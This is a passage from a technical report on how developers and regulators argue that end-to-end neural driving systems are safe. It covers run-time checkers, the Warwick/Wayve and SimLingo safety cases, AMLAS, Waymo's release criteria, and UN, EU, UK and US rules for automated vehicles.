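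The most doubtful assumption behind these checks is that they are independent of the network. Waymo's driving model outputs paths, along with objects and road layout that Waymo says it uses partly to validate the driving. The part of the model that generates the paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies mainly on these outputs, the path and the check could both fail to account for a person the model didn't detect. If the layer processes the lidar and radar data separately, the two systems could have far fewer errors in common. Waymo describes the layer as separate but doesn't report what share of errors it catches or what share both systems make.

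Waymo could estimate how much the layer lowers its crash rate by replaying the rejected paths in simulation and counting how many end in a crash. This would miss the unsafe paths the layer accepted, which Waymo would have to look for in crashes and near misses.

### Wayve's objection

Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that a pre-programmed system's safety logic "becomes brittle" in unusual situations (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). He said human drivers stay safe because they become more cautious when they do not know what will happen next.

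This objection is strong against detailed traffic rules. A checker that forbids crossing a solid line will block the car when a police officer waves it across, and programmers cannot list every exception. The objection is weaker against simple physical rules. The rule that stopped TFv6 at the painted wall only required the car not to drive into something solid, so it worked without anticipating painted walls. Simple rules can still cause false alarms, such as hard braking for harmless debris, and developers who rely on them have to measure these.

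Wayve's driving engine also uses its safety map to identify safe paths, so Wayve and Waymo may disagree less about whether to check for safety than about who should write the rules and how separate the check should be. Because the engine produces the map, its perception errors could affect both the map and the path, much as they do for the TFv6 guard. It is unclear from the public description whether a separate program can reject the engine's choice.

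Phil Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that Wayve's method is one way to handle unusual situations and that others may also succeed. But he expects safe driverless systems to take at least a decade to spread across the United States.

### Nissan, Mobileye, NVIDIA and Tesla

Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van in Japan in the year ending March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was hard to see how it makes decisions. An independent checker would partly address this problem, because Nissan could examine the checker without understanding the network. Nissan would still need to know how often the checker has to correct the network.

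Mobileye, which developed RSS and sells driving systems that compete with end-to-end ones, argues for combining specialised models with hand-written logic. According to its *Compound AI* (2025), RSS encodes "core safety principles that don't need to be learned". The company also uses separate sensing paths based on cameras, radar and lidar. Separate sensing matters to the independence of a check because a correct distance formula is of little use if the distance measurement is wrong.

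Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end system running in parallel with a "classical safety stack", which provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The end-to-end side runs NVIDIA's Alpamayo model, and NVIDIA calls the classical stack's perception and planning "safety-certified". As described, this design comes closest to meeting all four premises, because the classical stack can both perceive the scene and plan an alternative. Kani cites the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses the software and was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, but that award also covers crash protection and does not measure how often one system catches the other's mistakes.

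Tesla says the driver checks the network in its supervised cars. A driver's eyes and judgement mostly fail for different reasons than a camera-based network does, although glare can affect both. A Cybercab passenger has no controls for taking over, and Tesla does not make clear in its descriptions of the network whether an on-board checker replaces the driver. If there is no such checker, a safety case for the Cybercab would have to rely on evidence about the network alone to show that the car meets the target of one crash per 100 million miles.

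## Whole safety cases: published examples and what authorities ask for

Developers have to combine the results of whatever tests, bounds and run-time checks they use into one argument that the car is safe. Companies keep most of these arguments private, but a few developers and researchers have published outlines or extracts. New UN rules will require manufacturers of automated driving systems to write such an argument.

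### The Warwick and Wayve framework

Chen and colleagues partly filled in a safety-case template for Wayve's AV2.0. The template uses Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from the older format of claims, arguments and evidence. Writers who follow Assurance 2.0 look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) as well as supporting evidence, and they add side claims to justify steps in the reasoning. Each step must be one of five kinds: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, splitting it, calculating, or attaching evidence. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

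The template starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaces it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. It then divides the argument by the work people do instead of by the parts of the car, so it can accommodate a network that has no parts:

1. Three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.
2. Fifteen life-cycle steps within those phases, such as test planning and change management.
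3. Six factors for each step: people, tools, methods, materials, the working environment and measurement. The list comes from quality control in factories. "Materials" here include datasets, requirements and test results.

Measurement means checking the quality of each of the other five factors, so every step has ten sub-cases and the whole case has at least 150. One branch runs like this:

| Level | Content |
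|---|---|
| Top claim | The vehicle is acceptably safe. |
| Replacement claim | The vehicle meets all its requirements. |
| Side claim | The requirements are complete and correct. |
| Phase | After deployment |
| Life-cycle step | Change management |
| Factor | Methods: the process for managing changes is appropriate. |
| Evidence | Documented techniques for assessing a change's impact, re-testing the system, managing configurations, updating the safety case and informing stakeholders |
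| Measurement | Each document has passed an audit based on ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard. |

This branch is very important for an end-to-end network because retraining can change any part of its driving. But an auditor could confirm everything in the table and still not know whether the newest version stops for pedestrians.

The other published branches are similar. Chen and colleagues published three of their 15 worksheets, covering the materials for requirements, the people who test, and the methods used after deployment. Together these list 41 pieces of evidence, none of which records how the car drove. Nine are requirements documents and logs, 17 are résumés, and 15 are descriptions of procedures. The checks on them are 17 reviews of qualifications, 19 audits and five other reviews. A test manager, for instance, needs a relevant degree, experience of validating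 machine-learning models and an understanding of end-to-end architectures.

Suppose Wayve trained two networks with the same staff and procedures, and one stopped for 9,999 of every 10,000 pedestrians while the other stopped for 9,900. The three published worksheets could be identical for both networks. The difference would appear in the worksheet for testing materials, which Chen and colleagues did not print. Even there, test results would fill only a few of the 150 sub-cases, and the template gives them no more weight than a résumé.

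The side claim is another weak point, because replacing "safe" with "meets all its requirements" works only if the requirements are complete, and nobody can write complete requirements for recognising a pedestrian in an image. The published evidence for completeness is a set of review reports. The worksheets also have no column for defeaters, the main addition in Assurance 2.0. An assessor could add a defeater to the branch above, namely that re-test scenarios taken from faults in earlier versions may miss a fault created by the latest retraining.

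Chen and colleagues warn that people who maintain large safety cases by hand introduce inconsistencies. Their own table contains one, since the row for running tests repeats the claim about the staff who set up the test environment. They plan software that will draw the diagrams from the worksheets.

### The case for process evidence

Documents and qualifications still belong in a safety case, partly because the value of a test result depends on who designed the test. The invented shuttle passed 3,000 simulated crossings in which every pedestrian was an adult walking at a steady pace. A qualified test analyst, or a procedure for reviewing test cases, might have revealed before the simulation ran that the tests included no children and no one who changed pace.

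Process evidence also still applies after retraining. Miles driven with the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones, but a sound procedure for deciding what to re-test applies to both. Process evidence also helps with harms that are too rare to measure before launch. ISO 26262 takes the same approach to mistakes in written code. Nobody can count the undiscovered bugs, so the standard prescribes how carefully engineers must work.

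It is hard to know how much confidence a good process should add. In the conservative Bayesian calculation for road miles, a developer who started out 90% confident of having met the safety target needed about a seventh as many fatality-free miles as one who started out 10% confident. Good staff and procedures are a reason to start with more confidence, but nobody can tell from an audit report whether the figure should be 10% or 90%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are qualitative and cannot yet support arguments from complex evidence. Process evidence is therefore more convincing as a reason to trust the driving results than as a substitute for them.

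### The SimLingo safety case

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, started from behaviour instead. They wrote a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives using a camera and accepts text instructions phrased like speech. A passenger may tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it, a hazard that older driving systems lack.

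The team began with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They listed five functions, including processing camera information, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, stopping and reversing. They worked out what would happen if a function failed in each situation, rated the severity, likelihood and controllability of the result, and set safety goals for the top-priority hazards.

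An ordinary HARA covers only hazards. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car obeys a reasonable instruction. Without them, a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the goal of rejecting dangerous ones. The safety case therefore has two reusable patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both split the argument by driving situation.

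These goals are easier to test than "the vehicle is acceptably safe". A developer could test a safe and a dangerous instruction in each of the nine situations. If each of these 18 combinations passed 3,000 runs without a failure, the 54,000 runs would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for every goal. The tests would have to check the vehicle's path as well as the model's text, because other models of this type have produced text that their driving did not follow. Someone would also have to label each instruction as safe or dangerous, because "turn left now" can be either, depending on the oncoming traffic.

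The patterns barely address the hardest part of the argument. Responding to a pedestrian who steps out when nobody has given an instruction falls under the goal that SimLingo processes camera information properly. That goal is about as difficult to break down as the network itself.

The case clearly limits its top goal, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other road users who behave randomly. Real pedestrians do not behave randomly; they wait for gaps, hurry across and make eye contact with drivers. Extending the conclusion to real roads would require the added claim that failures in the simulator match failures outside it.

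The procedure for building the case also favours supporting evidence. In its last step, analysts search the system's documents for evidence that supports each lowest-level goal. They may repair weak spots in the patterns, but no step requires them to look for evidence against a goal, as Assurance 2.0 would.

### Trying AMLAS on an end-to-end network

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. The SMIRK team followed it for their pedestrian detector. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate it on a stop-sign detector in a modular pipeline and note that it mainly addresses supervised learning for perception and prediction. The table compares their example with an attempt to apply the same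 stages to a network that turns camera images into a path:

| Stage | Stop-sign detector | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Give the detector its share of the car's safety requirements | The network receives nearly all of them |
| 2. Requirements | Turn that share into detection scores, to be met in stated weather and light | No score on single images corresponds to safe driving |
| 3. Data | Collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced images | "Accurate" and "balanced" are hard to define |
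| 4. Learning | Record design choices and select a model | Much the same |
| 5. Verification | Score the detector on images its developers have not used | Let the network drive, mostly in simulation |
| 6. Deployment | Re-test on the car's hardware, then monitor | The same re-tests, but monitoring needs a separate source of information |

The first two stages are the hardest to apply to an end-to-end network. For a stop sign detector, engineers start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, divide it by the number of signs the car will encounter, and then account for each sign appearing in many camera frames. This leads to requirements such as detecting a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames and placing it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The second stage combines these requirements into a single score for the network. An end-to-end network doesn't report signs in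 individual frames, so the first stage can't break "stop at stop signs" down into more detailed requirements.

Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. Like a driving network, it outputs an action instead of a label. Defining the scope and the safety requirements was a significant challenge there too, and required clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work together.

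Some of the data stage still applies to end-to-end networks, such as checking that the recordings include fog, glare and damaged signs. But in the York example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove images with irrelevant signs. Removing images would not fix an end-to-end network's training set, because every German recording shows a car driving on the right. Accuracy also means something different than it does for a box drawn around a stop sign, because a recording of a driver rolling through the sign is accurate even though the driving is bad.

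Verifying an end-to-end network takes much more work than verifying a detector. The York example varies rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is, which gives 1,728 combinations if all are possible. Testers can score a detector on stored images of each combination. To support a claim of a failure rate below one in 1,000 in every combination, an end-to-end network would need about 5.2 million simulated drives for stop signs alone. AMLAS also includes a claim that the test platform represents the real one. This claim is fairly modest for a detector running on camera images, but for an end-to-end network it covers the whole simulator.

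The last stage is easier to apply. Developers often reduce the precision of a network's weights so that it will run on a car's computer, and they can repeat their tests on that computer whatever the architecture. Monitoring is harder, because something other than the network has to detect that the network missed a stop sign. An independent run-time checker can do this if the car has one. It also makes the first stage useful again, because engineers can divide the requirements between the network and the checker.

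### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo combines more kinds of evidence. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe 12 criteria that the company applies before it releases new software or expands its service. They fall into roughly five groups:

| Kind of evidence | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Analysis and engineering process | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, risk management |
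| Comparison with a model driver or a rule | Collision avoidance, rules of the road |
| Predicted rates | Collision risk, impeded progress |
| Close study of the worst cases | Vulnerable road users, high-severity scenarios, conservative severity estimates |
| Monitoring in service | Field safety |

To test collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. To estimate collision risk, it combines real collisions with simulations of what would have happened in near misses, then compares the predicted rate with a human benchmark. The impeded-progress criterion prevents a car from looking safe just because it keeps stopping. Reviewers also track how often they discover new high-severity scenarios, since a falling rate suggests that fewer remain unknown.

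The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, roll the software out gradually, or cap the miles driven in each city. If a new version might cause a serious crash as often as once every 500,000 miles, a cap of 100,000 miles limits the expected number of such crashes to 0.2 while Waymo collects evidence.

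A separate team writes the safety case and tests whether the criteria and methods are sound, and another reviewer checks for bias. This is a good way to find defeaters, but Favarò and colleagues describe all these people as internal to the company.

The paper's main gap is its lack of numerical targets. The board weighs the criteria together without formally ranking them. One failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked deployments. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a good overall collision rate could outweigh a poor result with cyclists. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* presents the crash record as confirmation of the company's predictions. The record would be a much stronger test if Waymo published the predicted crash rate before each release.

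Favarò and colleagues describe the criteria as independent of architecture, which is mostly true. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) sorts hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational ones, and six of the 12 criteria concern behaviour alone. A developer could apply those six to a pure end-to-end network unchanged. But the system safety criterion requires analysts to identify the causes of hazards in subsystems and components, and another criterion requires them to investigate the root causes of bugs. Both tasks are much harder when the network is the only component.

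### The UN rules on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries with other systems, such as the United States.

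Regulation 185 is probably not yet in force. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but in a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft and explained how countries can object. The treaty behind the regulation gives them six months to do so, which would run to the end of January 2027.

The rules contain few fixed tests. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. For an end-to-end network, the main duties would probably call for evidence like this:

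| Duty | Likely evidence for an end-to-end network |
|---|---|
| An audited safety management system for the whole life of the product | Procedures, staff and records of the kind in the Warwick and Wayve template |
| Credible test environments, including simulators | Comparisons of the network's driving on simulated and real images |
| No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent human's | Results from simulation, tracks and roads, for each hazard |
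| Monitoring and reporting after release | Crash and near-miss rates for each version of the weights |
| On-board storage of safety data | Enough sensor data to replay a crash through the network |

The comparison with a competent human driver is the hardest to demonstrate, because no manufacturer can drive enough miles before launch to show that its car causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. Authorities will therefore have to accept indirect comparisons, such as Waymo's tests against a model of an attentive driver.

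Authorities have not yet agreed how much evidence is enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises a guidance document that was still in draft in mid-2026. In October, officials held a first workshop on applying the rules. Until they agree, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer with a weak case would have a reason to take it to the least demanding authority.

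The rules don't favour an architecture. Siddartha Khastgir, who co-wrote the Warwick and Wayve framework, calls them "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A manufacturer has the same duties whether it submits a single network or a modular pipeline, but the effort may differ because the developer of a pipeline can offer component tests as additional evidence.

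### Supervised systems in Europe

Level 2 systems come under a different rule, UN Regulation 171, which treats the driver as part of the safety argument. The car must check that the driver is paying attention and give escalating warnings if they are not. The regulation also sets conditions for particular manoeuvres, such as lane changes. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer has to monitor the system after release.

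Regulation 171 does not prohibit end-to-end networks, but its conditions for each manoeuvre are easier to apply to a planner with a separate routine for changing lanes. Tesla argues more broadly that its system does not fit rules written for deterministic software.

Under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, a manufacturer can seek an exemption for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict and present test results showing at least equivalent safety. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid in its own country, while the European Commission decides whether to authorise a full approval. Other member states may accept the provisional approval in the meantime.

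Tesla used this exemption route to take Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. A learned design can be part of the reason a manufacturer needs an exemption, but the test for granting one is equivalent safety, whatever the design.

### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that drive without anyone monitoring them. The government can authorise a car only if it is satisfied that the car can travel "safely and legally" by itself. The Act also requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

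A company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the regulator can investigate incidents and suspend an authorisation. In June 2025 the government announced plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

The Act defines self-driving by whether a person controls or monitors the vehicle, regardless of how the software works. A developer such as Wayve can therefore qualify without dividing its network into modules, but it must convince the regulator that the network is safe.

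### The United States

American manufacturers do not need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets the federal safety standards, which mainly concern equipment and crash protection, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect. These standards include no test of how well software drives, and they do not require a safety case for it. Some states add their own conditions, such as California's permits for testing and operating driverless cars.

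The United States supported the new UN rules, and in January 2026 its representative said the country planned to publish the draft global version for public comment. Supporting a global technical regulation commits a country to consider it through its own rule-making process, but not to adopt it.

The existing federal standards affect the vehicle's design more than the network's. A car without a steering wheel or pedals can conflict with standards that assume a human driver, whether its software is modular or end-to-end. If a car has ordinary controls and meets the equipment standards, its manufacturer can sell it with either kind of software, and the federal government may not examine how that software drives until something goes wrong.
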